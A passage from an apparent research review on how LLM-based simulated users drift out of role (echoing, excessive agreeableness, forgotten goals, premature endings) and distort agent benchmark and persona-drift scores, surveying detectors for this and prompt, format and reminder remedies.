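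Making the simulator more assistant-like didn't make the agents look better, which is surprising because a user who finds the bugs should make the work easier. This is possibly because the help is often guesswork. In one example, an unaltered simulator playing a user who had asked for a multiplayer game about rats told the agent that a function didn't exist, then guessed at the fix, hedging with "probably" and "might". The real user had written things like "i need help" and asked for better models and sound.

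A simulated user that forgets its goal can also make an agent look better if the researchers score the agent on the user's last request. In another unaltered replay, the simulated user wanted an Android app for free calls. When the agent explained that it couldn't deliver a working one, the simulated user dropped the idea and asked for a simple calculator, which the agent built. The real user had received a similar explanation and answered "ok". The agent succeeded on the last request but failed on the original goal.

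These experiments introduced a failure into every conversation in a set, so the figures measure its effect when it always happens. If a simulator approved faulty work in only one conversation in ten, the average rating would rise by about 0.1 instead of 1.02, assuming conversations don't affect each other. Deliberately introduced failures may also differ from spontaneous ones, which can start partway through a conversation and come and go.

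### Task scores change with the simulator

Naous and colleagues found the largest published gap by keeping GPT-4o as the assistant and changing only the model playing the user. Each simulator had 10 conversations about each of 65 tasks, in which it wanted help with either a maths word problem or a short Python program.

| Simulated user | GPT-4o's score as the assistant |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 74.6% |
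| GPT-4o-mini (prompted) | 73.2% |
| UserLM-8b (trained on real users' messages) | 57.4% |

The assistant's score fell 17 points even though the assistant hadn't changed. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic users, who reveal information at varying speeds and phrase it less directly. Their data show two flaws in the trained simulator that may also have contributed. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in its goal, against about 85% for the prompted simulators, so the assistant sometimes had less information. It also added demands that weren't in the task, at a rate of 43.8% against 1.1% for GPT-4o.

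Some of those demands were harmless examples, but about a fifth set a name, such as calling the function "rabbit". If the program checking the answers calls the function by its original name, an assistant that obeys the simulated user would fail a task it had solved. Naous and colleagues also had to add rules to filter noise from the trained simulator in this experiment. They report no score for people working on the same 65 tasks, so the true figure could be closer to 57% or to 75%.

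This result shows that task scores depend on the simulator. It is weaker evidence about role collapse because the gap could come from assistant bias, which shifts the whole score, not just the change over a conversation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran the full τ-bench protocol with 451 people on 165 tasks and compared the results with those from 31 simulators. The simulators cooperated too much and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more uniformly positive feedback than people, who made finer distinctions across eight aspects of quality.

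*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents looked better with simulated users than with human participants on moderately difficult tasks, and worse on hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

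The two studies are compatible because a simulator can inflate an agent's average score even if it lowers the score on the hardest tasks. An obliging simulated customer helps an agent that needs only a little patience and clear information. On a hard task, the simulator has more conditions to keep track of, and if it drops one, the agent can fail without having made a mistake. This explanation is a guess, as neither study separates the effect of role collapse from that of the simulators' other faults.

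Opposite errors make the overall average a poor check on a simulator's accuracy. If a simulator raised the tested model's score by 8 points on half the tasks and lowered it by 8 on the other half, the average would match the one from human users even though every task's score was wrong. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, which an average over all users would not show.

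Some scores barely reflect role collapse. In the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, 93% of conversations ended in a deal, but about a third of those conversations contained echoing, in which the customer started to talk like the seller. A benchmark that counted completed deals would have given these agents a high score without revealing the echoing.

### When researchers compare models

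A simulator's bias can differ between tested models because the simulator reacts to what each one writes. These differences can distort a comparison, whereas a bias that added 10 points to every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged.

Luo and Laban measured how strongly the partner affects the simulator's text. They generated 10 conversations for each of 500 personas in each of nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. They converted only the client's messages from each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then computed the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when conversations with the same persona lie close together and apart from the others.

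With GPT-4o-mini as the responder, the silhouette score was about 0.6 or higher whichever model played the client. When GPT-4o-mini played the client and DeepSeek-V3.2 responded, the score fell to 0.10. The average distance between conversations with the same persona rose from about 0.09 to 0.34, while the distance between personas stayed around 0.5. The client's model mostly affected how much the conversations varied. The responder's model had more influence on the overall pattern, even though the data did not include the responder's words.

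In a test, the responder is the tested model, so the same simulator with the same personas would produce consistent users for one tested model and scattered users for another. The two models would in effect be tested on different users. However, the study doesn't show that the scattered users were out of role, and the client's model still had the largest effect on echoing.

An agreeable simulator can also hide a real difference between models. In one of the replays by Zhou and colleagues, the simulated user asked two agents for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files. The other supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator, and its workspace was empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so the two agents would get equal scores on user satisfaction.

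Zhou and colleagues also tested how well six simulators reproduce a ranking of nine agents. A judge model labelled each user reaction, and an agent's score rose with acceptance and fell with corrections and rejections. The reference ranking used the same method on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

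The simulator built to SimulatorArena's recipe did best on this test, with τ = 0.67. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, it put 30 pairs in the same order as real users did and 6 in the wrong order. A simulator running on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 26 pairs right and 10 wrong. It resembled real users more closely on the study's other measures, so resembling real users is evidently a different ability from ranking models as they do.

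The scoring formula has its own weakness because it counts the end of a conversation as a sign of satisfaction. A user who leaves because the agent is useless adds a point, as a satisfied user does. Real users also leave for both reasons, so the reference ranking has the same flaw. But a simulator that leaves at different times than real users would change the scores even if the agents performed the same.

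In another test, Zhou and colleagues instructed the simulator to be lenient towards one agent, excusing its errors and praising it more warmly. Kendall's τ fell by only 0.04 because most pairs of agents don't include the favoured one, but the result for that agent would still be misleading.

### Do persona-drift scores depend on the simulator too?

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured persona drift using only simulated users. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a bard or a ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the characters from the average activation when the model answered as itself. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high position on it means the model is in its default assistant character, and they measure drift as a fall along it.

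The models then talked to simulated users about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI, in 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 exchanges each. They mostly stayed near the assistant end in the coding and writing conversations but moved far from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones.

#### Who played the user

Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each simulated the users in a separate set of conversations. All three tested models drifted with all three simulators, so a quirk of one simulator can't explain the result. But the simulators are all assistant models with similar post-training, so they could share a fault that explains it.

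A person read every transcript to check that the conversation was natural, which is more than many studies do. But a conversation can sound natural even when the simulated user has left its role. In the budget dialogue that Luo and Laban printed, the client's question about making a budget sounds natural, but the client is the wrong person to ask it. Lu and colleagues don't score whether the simulated users kept to their personas, so the conversations offer no direct way to split the observed change into its two parts.

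Their prompt guards against several kinds of collapse. It tells the simulator to mimic a human seeking help and not act like an assistant, to avoid politeness, to keep to about two sentences and to carry on instead of saying goodbye. It also states that the purpose of the role play is "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the partner, and that wording could push the simulators towards provocative messages. The wording alone doesn't produce drift, since it was the same for every subject and the models hardly drifted when the subject was code. But it may have had more effect in conversations about feelings or consciousness, where there is more to provoke.

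Conversations that ended early probably had little effect on the results. The average at each point covers only the conversations that got that far, and Lu and colleagues dropped any point with fewer than 10, so the selection problem from the invented example could arise here too. But they analysed 15,000 user messages per tested model. If these came from all 1,200 of each model's conversations, the average conversation lasted 12.5 of a possible 15 exchanges.

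#### The last message matters most

Lu and colleagues also used a regression on embeddings of the user's latest message to predict the model's position along the Assistant Axis in its next reply. The message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

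If that is right, a curve of the model's drift largely reflects what the simulated user was writing at each point. The position would fall over 15 exchanges if the user's messages became steadily more emotional, even if the tested model reacted to each message the same way at the end as at the beginning. The curve would also move if the simulator changed the subject or stopped expressing distress.

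The regression may exaggerate how much the individual message matters. Messages about code differ greatly from messages about grief, and the models' positions also differ between those subjects. A regression over all four subjects could therefore reach a high figure from the differences between subjects alone. Repeating it within only the therapy-like conversations would show how much the individual message matters when the subject stays the same.

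Lu and colleagues found that requests for practical instructions, technical questions and editing tasks kept models in their assistant character, while emotional disclosure and pressure to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. When role collapse makes a simulated distressed user assistant-like, the user stops disclosing and starts talking about checklists and next steps, so the tested model should move back towards its assistant character. The measured drift would then be too small, and a model that behaves badly with vulnerable people could pass the test.

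#### Holding the user's side fixed

Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment without simulated users. They asked Qwen 3 32B to play one of the 275 characters and answer an unrelated question, then sent a harmful request from a fixed list as the second message. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request (r between 0.39 and 0.52). A drifting simulator cannot have caused this correlation, because the researchers wrote the user's messages in advance. However, the conversations had only two exchanges, so the experiment did not test long ones.

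Researchers can also insert a fixed question into a long conversation, as Li and colleagues did to test whether chatbots kept following their instructions. This removes the effect of the simulator's latest message, which may have the most influence, but the earlier messages remain in the tested model's input.

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, measures drift as the difference between a model's score with a session as context and its score with filler as context. One test asks for a single bash command with no introduction or formatting, and a short program checks compliance without an LLM judge. The filler separates the effect of a session's content from the effect of its length. A control for role collapse would instead need the same kind of conversation with a user who stays in role.

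Zhou and colleagues deliberately altered the simulator but scored the quality of the work and the interaction rather than persona drift, while Lu and colleagues measured persona drift without altering the simulator. It is therefore well established that task scores depend on the simulator, but only likely that persona-drift scores do.

Researchers could settle the question by combining the two designs. They would repeat the therapy-like conversations and, in half of them, have the simulated user start giving advice at the fifth exchange. They would ask the tested model the same question at the fifteenth exchange of every conversation. If the model ended up closer to the assistant end in the altered half, that would show that drift scores depend on the simulator staying in role, and the gap between the halves would be an estimate of Pₜ. If the model ended up at the same point in both halves,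 drift curves from imperfect simulators would be more trustworthy than the evidence so far suggests.

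## How can role collapse be detected?

Researchers have to know in which conversations the simulator left its role so they can separate its drift from the tested model's. Studies produce too many transcripts for people to read them all, so researchers rely on automatic detectors. These detectors look for collapse in ordinary conversations, whereas planted tests like the quiz question show how easily a simulator leaves its role when invited to. Most detectors catch only some of the four forms of collapse.

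### Judges that read the whole transcript

Role collapse is usually detected with an LLM judge. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to identify which speaker echoed and when. The judge received the whole conversation and a description of both roles, with a separate prompt for each kind of negotiation. The hotel prompt lists warning signs, such as a customer who writes "We have availability" or welcomes guests.

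To validate the judge, AI researchers labelled a sample of conversations using the same instructions, without seeing its labels. Their labels matched the judge's on 91.1% of conversations. The researchers confirmed 86.7% of the judge's flags (its precision), and the judge flagged 95.1% of the cases they found (its recall). The study gives the sample size as 150, but the published rates fit 90 conversations exactly, 30 from each kind of negotiation. In that case, the judge wrongly flagged 6 conversations and missed 2 cases.

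The judge had flagged half the conversations in the sample but about a third of those in the whole study, so the sample underrepresents the cases the judge missed. Adjusting for this lowers recall to about 91% and gives a false-positive rate (the share of clean conversations that the judge flags) of about 6.5%.

The human reviewers labeled each conversation only yes or no, so their agreement with the judge is no evidence that it identifies the right agent or the right message. The finding that echoing begins around turn 7.6 depends on the judge's unchecked answers.

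Shekkizhar and colleagues also ran three other judge models on a sample of transcripts, and these agreed with GPT-4o on 79.6% to 88.9% of them. Almost all the disagreements go in one direction. GPT-4.1 differed from GPT-4o on about 20 conversations in 100 and flagged about 18 more, so it must have flagged nearly everything GPT-4o did, plus about 19 others. The judges seem to apply the same concept of echoing with different thresholds. Comparing simulators is therefore safer than relying on any single rate, as long as one judge rates them all.

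Luo and Laban used Qwen-max as their judge. It also received the whole conversation and both roles, but it gave a single yes or no per conversation, regardless of which speaker had slipped. Against human labels, it had a precision of 0.974 and a recall of 0.861. The two human annotators, who shared a definition, agreed on 92% of 200 randomly chosen conversations.

Both judges check whether a speaker takes over the partner's role, so they detect the assistant-like form of collapse. They miss agreeable simulators by design. Under the negotiation study's instructions, an agent is consistent if it keeps its identity while compromising, so a customer who meekly accepts store credit would pass.

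#### Judges that also know the user's instructions

A judge must know the simulated user's goal to check whether the user has forgotten it. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, used a review prompt asking a judge to label each of the simulated user's errors by type and severity. One type is giving a factual detail, such as a postcode, that isn't in the user's instructions. The judge also marks whether a critical error hindered the agent or helped it succeed when it shouldn't have.

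*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same family, used this kind of review to pick its simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol read the user's instructions and the conversations, then classified the errors in each user message from three candidate simulators. The comparison included a small, weak agent as well as strong ones, because a simulator that behaves well with a strong agent may not behave well with a weak one.

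### Repeated probe questions

Luo and Laban's other detector is the set of questions about values, coping and motivation that they asked the simulator before and during the dialogue. The later questions go to a separate call to the same model, with the same persona and the conversation so far. The answers never enter the conversation, so the questions can't disturb it. For each question, the drift after t turns is

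Driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer given before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer after t turns, and E turns an answer into an embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so an unchanged answer scores 0. A cosine of 0.9 gives a drift of 0.1, and the largest possible score is 2.

Luo and Laban justify the measure with a theoretical argument. They assume that rewording an answer barely moves its embedding, so a large distance should mean that the content has changed. They don't compare the scores with human labels of role collapse, but their results allow a rough check. Relabelling the history removed all the echoing that people could find but only slightly reduced drift on the probes.

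A model can answer the probes correctly and still act out of role. The persona stays in its input throughout, so answering a direct question about the character is mostly reading comprehension, which assistant models do well. The client in the budget dialogue could probably have told a researcher that money worries kept it awake, then gone back to writing "You've got this". Similarly, many simulators in the goal-tracking study by Mehri and colleagues broke rules that had just been repeated to them in an up-to-date checklist.

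The formula can also mistake a reasonable change for drift, since someone who receives good advice may honestly describe their way of coping differently afterwards. Probes are best suited to detecting persona drift, and they could reveal a forgotten goal if one of the questions were about it. They give no direct evidence about how the simulator treats its partner or when it leaves the conversation.

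### Activation along the user-role direction

With an open model, researchers can measure the simulator's activation along the user-role direction while it writes. Jeong and colleagues use activations from layer 11 of Qwen 3.5 9B, because adding the direction changed the model's style most at layers 11 to 13. The method needs no judge and gives one number per message, which can be plotted over the whole conversation.

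To test whether the number is meaningful, they compared it with an LLM judge's ratings of how closely 3,150 simulated maths students resembled real ones. The correlation was moderate and weakened after they controlled for message length, since shorter messages both look more like real users' messages and score higher on the direction.

| What the judge rated | Correlation | After controlling for length |
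|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.518 | 0.381 |
| Interaction style | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| Overall | 0.426 | 0.314 |

Activation shares about 10% of its variation (the squared correlation) with the overall rating after controlling for length, and about 2% with the rating for interaction style, where role collapse would show. The 3,150 conversations also came from seven prompts. If better prompts raise both activation and ratings, the two could correlate across prompts even if activation didn't predict quality among conversations from the same prompt.

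Activation is therefore a reasonable signal that a simulator's style is moving towards the assistant's. It is too weak to establish role collapse in a single conversation, and Jeong and colleagues didn't test it against conversations that people had labelled as role collapse. Measuring it also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on simulators that run on closed models such as GPT-5.4.

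### AI-text detectors

Commercial detectors estimate how likely it is that a person wrote a text. Naous and colleagues ran one of them, Pangram, on 2,000 opening messages from each prompted simulator, and each simulator's average score was between 0% and 3%. The average was about 90% for real users and 78% to 80% for trained simulators.

The wide gap is in the style of the first message, so it shows assistant bias. The detector's score would be a poor measure of collapse over a long conversation because a prompted simulator that starts near zero can hardly score lower. A trained simulator that starts near 80% could show a decline, but Naous and colleagues used only messages of 50 to 200 tokens, to give the detector enough text, and later user messages are often just a few words.

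The scores also don't track how well prompted simulators stay in role. GPT-4o looked the most human of the four, at 3.3%, but was the most likely to answer its own quiz question. Llama3.2-1b-Instruct scored 0.14% but stayed in role twice as often.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users for coding agents, used a direct comparison instead of the commercial detector. GPT-6 Luna received two versions of the same interaction, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and had to pick the real one. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the version that came first. The score is the distance in percentage points between the judge's accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. A simulator prompted with a goal scored 42.2 on single turns and 44.4 on whole sessions, so the judge was right about 92% and 94% of the time.

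The judge identified the simulator from a single turn almost as often as from a whole session, so most of what the judge noticed was probably there from the start. This test also requires a recording of the real user, which a new test scenario doesn't have.

### Goals and endings

A scripted environment can detect when a simulator forgets its goal, without using a judge. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulators long instructions for booking trips, including the order in which to try the options and a fallback if they all failed. The software fixes in advance which bookings will succeed, so it can compute what a faithful user would request at every step and count any other request as an error. In one example, the instructions were to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but after Monday failed the simulator skipped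 to Friday.

The comparison uses the assistant's bookings, so the assistant's mistakes could make a faithful simulator seem unfaithful. Teja and colleagues checked for this and found that the assistant got fewer than 0.4% of booking details wrong.

The simulator's score depended heavily on how the assistant worded its replies. With Qwen3 235B as the simulator, 62.8% of the 500 workflows went exactly as instructed when the assistant named only the task that had succeeded or failed. This rose to 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, so the simulator didn't have to track them. A team that validates its simulator with one assistant therefore can't assume the result will hold with another, particularly one that writes shorter replies.

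The method works only for tasks with a known correct path. A worried patient or a lonely chatbot user has no such path.

Endings at the wrong time are the hardest form of role collapse to detect automatically. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, has human annotators play the user who asked the original question. The annotators see the transcript and the context that the user had in mind but left out, and the study uses their answers to check whether the simulated user stopped where a person would. This is slow, but it tests the decision to stop against the user's needs.

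### When collapse is rare, most flags are wrong

Luo and Laban's judge has a precision of 0.974, but it flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations across nine pairings of models, with an average of 11%. If the human annotators were right, all of these flags were false alarms.

The published accuracy figures suggest a similar rate. Luo and Laban don't report a false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from the other numbers. Suppose E of 1,000 validation conversations contain echoing.

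- With a recall of 0.861, the judge catches 0.861E and misses 0.139E.
- With a precision of 0.974, 2.6% of its flags are false, which comes to 0.023E false alarms.
- With an agreement of 0.860, the judge and the people differ on 140 conversations, so 0.139E + 0.023E = 140, and E is about 864.

The judge flagged about 20 of the 136 clean conversations, a false-positive rate of 15%. Its precision was high because about 86% of the validation conversations contained echoing, which left few chances for a false alarm. The same judge would have lower precision on a set with fewer collapses.

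| Conversations that really collapsed | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 740 | 20 | 97% |
| 20% | 172 | 117 | 60% |
| 5% | 43 | 139 | 24% |
| 1% | 9 | 145 | 6% |

An echoing rate of 5% is realistic, since GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of the negotiations. At that rate, only about a quarter of the flags would be right. For the judge in the negotiation study, which has a false-positive rate of 6.5%, about 42% would be right. As simulators improve and echo less often, a smaller share of the same judge's flags will be right.

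The 15% is uncertain. An echoing rate of 86% is higher than people found in any of Luo and Laban's nine pairings, where the average was 38%, so it isn't clear which conversations they used for the validation. If they used 50, as in their other samples, the published figures would fit one false alarm among seven clean conversations. The relabelled conversations are better evidence because people read all of them. If 5% of conversations collapsed, 60% of flags would be correct with a false-positive rate of 3%, and 16% with a rate of 24%.

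A team can correct its overall rate even when it can't trust individual flags. If q is the share of conversations flagged, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the true share of collapsed conversations is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the judge flags 18.2% of transcripts, with a recall of 0.861 and a false-positive rate f of 14.6%, the estimated collapse rate p is 5%. If f were really 11%, the same flags would imply a collapse rate of 9.6%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of f, which the team should get by having people read a sample of its own transcripts, including ones the judge did not flag.

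### Using a detector in a drift study

A team should choose the judge model, its prompt and the definition of a slip before it has any drift scores. The judges in the negotiation study differed so much in what they counted as a slip that a team choosing after seeing the scores could, even unintentionally, pick the one that removes the awkward conversations. With a pilot like the one in *J-tau*, the team makes these choices early and can reject a bad simulator before it spoils any data.

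The detector should rate only the simulator. A judge that gives one verdict for both speakers will also flag conversations in which the tested model drifted, and removing those would discard the behavior the study is measuring. *RoleFUZZER* uses a monitor to check the simulated user's messages and a separate judge to score the tested model, and it doesn't pass the judge's scores to the monitor or the simulator.

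Rating only the simulator's side doesn't remove the tested model's influence on the judge, which still needs that model's messages as context. In Luo and Laban's relabelled conversations, false alarms were three to four times as common when the partner was DeepSeek-V3.2 as when it was GPT-4o-mini. Some of these false alarms may have been about the partner, since the judge rated both speakers. Even so, a study comparing these two as tested models could wrongly discard far more conversations for one than for the other, so the human check should cover each tested model separately.

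The team should then report its results with and without the flagged conversations. At 5% collapse, Luo and Laban's judge would remove 182 of every 1,000 conversations, including 139 sound ones, and leave in 7 collapsed ones. If the two results agree, the flagged conversations have little effect on the conclusion. If they differ, neither is the true figure, because discarding transcripts can bias the sample. The team then needs the controlled comparison with a steady partner.

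*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports the success rate on τ²-Bench both as it stands and without the failures that a judge blamed on the user or the test environment.

| User | Success | Success without those failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, no added method | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The correction has to apply to both rows because real people cause failures too. Comparing the corrected simulator with uncorrected people would give a gap of 0.20 instead of 0.06. The correction also removes only failures. When a simulator's mistake leads to an undeserved success, as with the errors that the *SEATauBench* judge marks as helpful, that success stays in the results and makes the agent look better than it is.

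### What each detector catches

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | Forms it can catch | Forms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of roles | whole transcript, both roles | yes or no, sometimes the speaker and message | assistant-like | agreeable, forgotten goal, wrong ending |
| Judge of user errors | transcript, user's instructions | type and severity of each error | forgotten goal, some early endings | agreeable behaviour that breaks no instruction |
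| Probe questions | answers before and during the conversation | distance between answers | persona drift, a forgotten goal if asked about | assistant-like messages, wrong ending |
| User-role activation | the simulator's activations | one number per message | drift towards an assistant's style | forgotten goal, wrong ending, most agreeable behaviour |
| AI-text detector | single messages of 50 tokens or more | estimated chance that a person wrote it | none directly, only assistant-like style | all four as changes during a conversation |
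| Scripted environment | requests and their expected order | first wrong step, share of tasks done as instructed | forgotten goal, stopping before the task is done | assistant-like or agreeable tone |
| People replaying the conversation | transcript, user's hidden context | whether a person would have stopped there | wrong ending | whatever the annotators aren't asked about |

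## Can prompts and conversation format keep a simulator in role?

Keeping the simulator in role from the start would be better than finding collapsed conversations afterwards, because discarding them can bias a study. The easiest methods to try don't change the model's weights. Researchers have rewritten the role instructions, changed the format of the replies and the conversation history, inserted reminders during the conversation, and altered the model's activations while it generates text.

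### Stronger role instructions

Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote three versions of the role description for their negotiating agents. In the hotel negotiations, the minimal version described the customer only as a customer agent. A fuller version instructed the agent to act like someone who needs a room and is looking for the best value. The strongest version specified that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. The rest of the prompt, including the budget and the scoring rules, stayed the same.

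Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across the three versions, and results for OpenAI's models were mixed. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that better prompts can reduce echoing but not eliminate it, and they compare it to hallucination.

The strongest prompt told the customer whose interests to serve, but it didn't forbid the customer to confirm bookings or offer further assistance, as echoing customers did. All three versions called the model a "customer agent", which is close to "customer service agent", a job on the seller's side. The strongest version also contradicted itself, saying that the customer was booking a room for itself and, in an unchanged line further down, that it was booking on behalf of a human. A sentence or two about loyalty is evidently not enough for a model as prone to echoing as Gemini-2.5-Flash. A prompt that described the customer as a guest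 and listed the phrases to avoid might do better, but the study didn't include one.

#### The perspective lock

A role instruction can also look very effective when there is no comparison without it. In *ISE*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated training conversations for agents that operate a computer. A rule called "perspective lock" tells their simulated users to remain providers of information, not requesters. The wording is odd, since users mostly make requests, but the aim is to stop the simulator from acting like an assistant. Other rules tell it to match its language to the persona's experience, ask for one new thing at a time, and respond to what the agent has done on the computer.

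Luo and colleagues searched 202,997 simulated user messages for 23 phrases typical of assistants, such as "I'd be happy to", and found them in only 40 messages (0.02%). This is much weaker evidence that the simulators stayed in role than it seems.

- A phrase list catches stock openings but probably misses most role slips. A user who writes "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" has left its role without using a stock phrase.
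- The search covered only finished conversations. The researchers discarded any conversation in which the simulator didn't declare the task complete within the turn limit, and a confused simulator may be more likely to fail that test.
- Every conversation used the perspective lock, so there is no rate without it. The conversations averaged about eight user messages, and the user was giving orders to an agent, which may be an easy role to keep.

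The 0.02% therefore shows that the finished data contain few stock assistant phrases. It doesn't show how much the perspective lock contributed.

### Making each reply state its role

Another remedy is to make the model state its role before every message. Shekkizhar and colleagues had each agent fill in two fields, a short description of its role and then the message, and passed only the message to the other agent. An agent playing a customer would write something like "customer looking for a hotel room" before addressing the hotel.

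With this format, echoing fell to about 9% in the three sales domains, a lower rate than extra reasoning achieved. Shekkizhar and colleagues read the reasoning of several models and found that it rarely included a check on whether a message suited the assigned role. In one case, a Gemini-2.5-Pro customer reasoned that it had the offer stored in its own system and should wrap up politely, as a hotel clerk might. Reasoning models can think at length without considering which side they are on, and the role field may work better because it requires them to do so.

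However, a simulator can name its role and still leave it. In another case, an o3 model playing a customer called itself a customer agent in its reasoning and then wrote a supplier's sales proposal.

The 9% covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, in 24 configurations. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out the Gemini models because those models couldn't combine tools with structured replies, so the remedy is untested on the model that echoed most. Comparing the 9% with the study's overall average of about a third would be misleading, because that average includes Gemini. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 already echoed in no more than 13% of conversations in any domain, so they had little room to improve. Most of the gain must have come from models such as GPT-4o, which had echoed in up to 58% of conversations.

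A role field also doesn't directly address the other forms of role collapse. A simulated customer can correctly describe itself as a customer and still accept store credit that its instructions rule out, or leave before the refund arrives. Adding a field for what the user still wants might help the simulator keep its goal and end the conversation at the right time. This field would resemble the updated checklist that Mehri and colleagues gave their simulators. With the checklist, the simulators followed their rules better but still broke many of them.

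### Relabelling the history

Luo and Laban reformat what the simulator reads instead of what it writes. Their software stores the conversation as a neutral list of speakers and messages.

Hₜ = ((s₁, c₁), (s₂, c₂), …, (sₜ, cₜ))

Here sₖ is the speaker of message k (client or responder) and cₖ is the message's text. Before model i writes, the software converts this list into that model's view.

Cₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = ((φᵢ(s₁), c₁), (φᵢ(s₂), c₂), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ))

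The function φᵢ(s) returns SELF if s is model i and PARTNER otherwise. The words and their order don't change. In the budget dialogue, for example, the responder's suggestion to start with goals would be labeled PARTNER in the client's context and SELF in the responder's. Luo and Laban call this method egocentric context projection. It needs no training or extra model calls, and it can be extended to larger groups by numbering the partners.

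This change removed all the echoing the annotators could find but reduced persona drift only slightly, so a client that can identify its own messages can evidently still move away from its character. Luo and Laban measured the drift on 50 personas, with three conversations each and up to 20 messages per conversation. The largest effect, on GPT-4o-mini's answers about coping with stress, was 0.75 standard deviations, and the smallest was 0.05.

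#### A remedy or a repair?

The new format may work partly because it corrects the mismatched labels that Luo and Laban blame for the echoing. Software that already swaps the labels for the simulator doesn't have this mismatch, so it may gain much less from the format.

The echoing study is a useful comparison because its customer agents seem to have had correct role labels already. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe each agent as keeping its own version of the conversation. They also print code that finds the last message labelled "assistant" in an agent's history and adds a reminder of that agent's identity to it, which makes sense only if "assistant" marks the agent's own messages. The code comes from a side experiment, so it is strong but indirect evidence about the main one.

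If the labels were correct, wrong labels can't explain why Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in around two thirds of negotiations. Judge errors can't explain it either, because the judge wrongly flagged only a small share of clean conversations. However, the two studies share no models, and bargaining over a hotel room is very different from chatting with a peer about money, so relabelling might have solved the whole problem in one setting but little of it in the other.

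Replacing the "assistant" label on the simulator's own messages might also help. Researchers could test this by running the same personas in three formats.

| History format | Labels match the speaker | Own messages labelled "assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared transcript | no, for one of the two models | depends on the model |
| Swapped chat template | yes | yes |
| SELF and PARTNER | yes | no |

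If echoing disappeared with the swapped template too, Luo and Laban's method would mainly be fixing a software fault. If it disappeared only with the SELF and PARTNER labels, their wording would matter as well.

In either case, teams can easily check their own software by printing the exact input the simulator receives before its third message. If the tested model's replies are labeled there as the simulator's own output, the team should fix that before trying anything else.

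### Reminders during the conversation

If a simulator leaves its role partway through a dialogue, an obvious remedy is to repeat the role at intervals. How well this works depends heavily on where the software puts the reminder.

Every few turns, Shekkizhar and colleagues added the agent's identity to its own last message in the history. The model treated the addition as part of its normal writing and began to copy it. In one example, the customer agent told the hotel that the reservation was confirmed, asked whether there was anything else it could help with, and then printed the heading of the hidden reminder followed by "You are a customer agent." The reminder revealed the experiment to the other agent and didn't correct the role error. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the reminders often increased role confusion, but give no rates.

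We would expect this failure from the chat format. Text under the "assistant" label shows the model how it has been writing, so the model is likely to keep writing that way. A separate message avoids this problem.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre and colleagues, 2025) took that approach to goals. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), short goal reminders at fixed turns reliably reduced drift in the study's simulated users. The study measured drift as the distance between the model's output and that of a goal-consistent reference, and found that this distance levels off over a conversation instead of growing without limit. That would help long tests, because a simulator that settles at a stable distance from its goal distorts late scores about as much as middle ones.

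#### Comparing types of reminder

Leins and colleagues built on Dongre's reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with high or moderate symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek always played the friend.

After every four messages, all four models rated the symptoms visible in those messages, which gave seven ratings per conversation. They used an 18-item questionnaire designed for observers of adults with ADHD, with a total score from 0 to 54. A falling score counted as drift, because it meant the student was becoming less restless and distracted.

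There were six conditions.

- A control group received no reminders.
- Two groups received a short reminder to remember the persona and reflect it naturally, either after the second, fourth and sixth ratings or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting point.
- Two groups received the complete persona description again, on the same two schedules.
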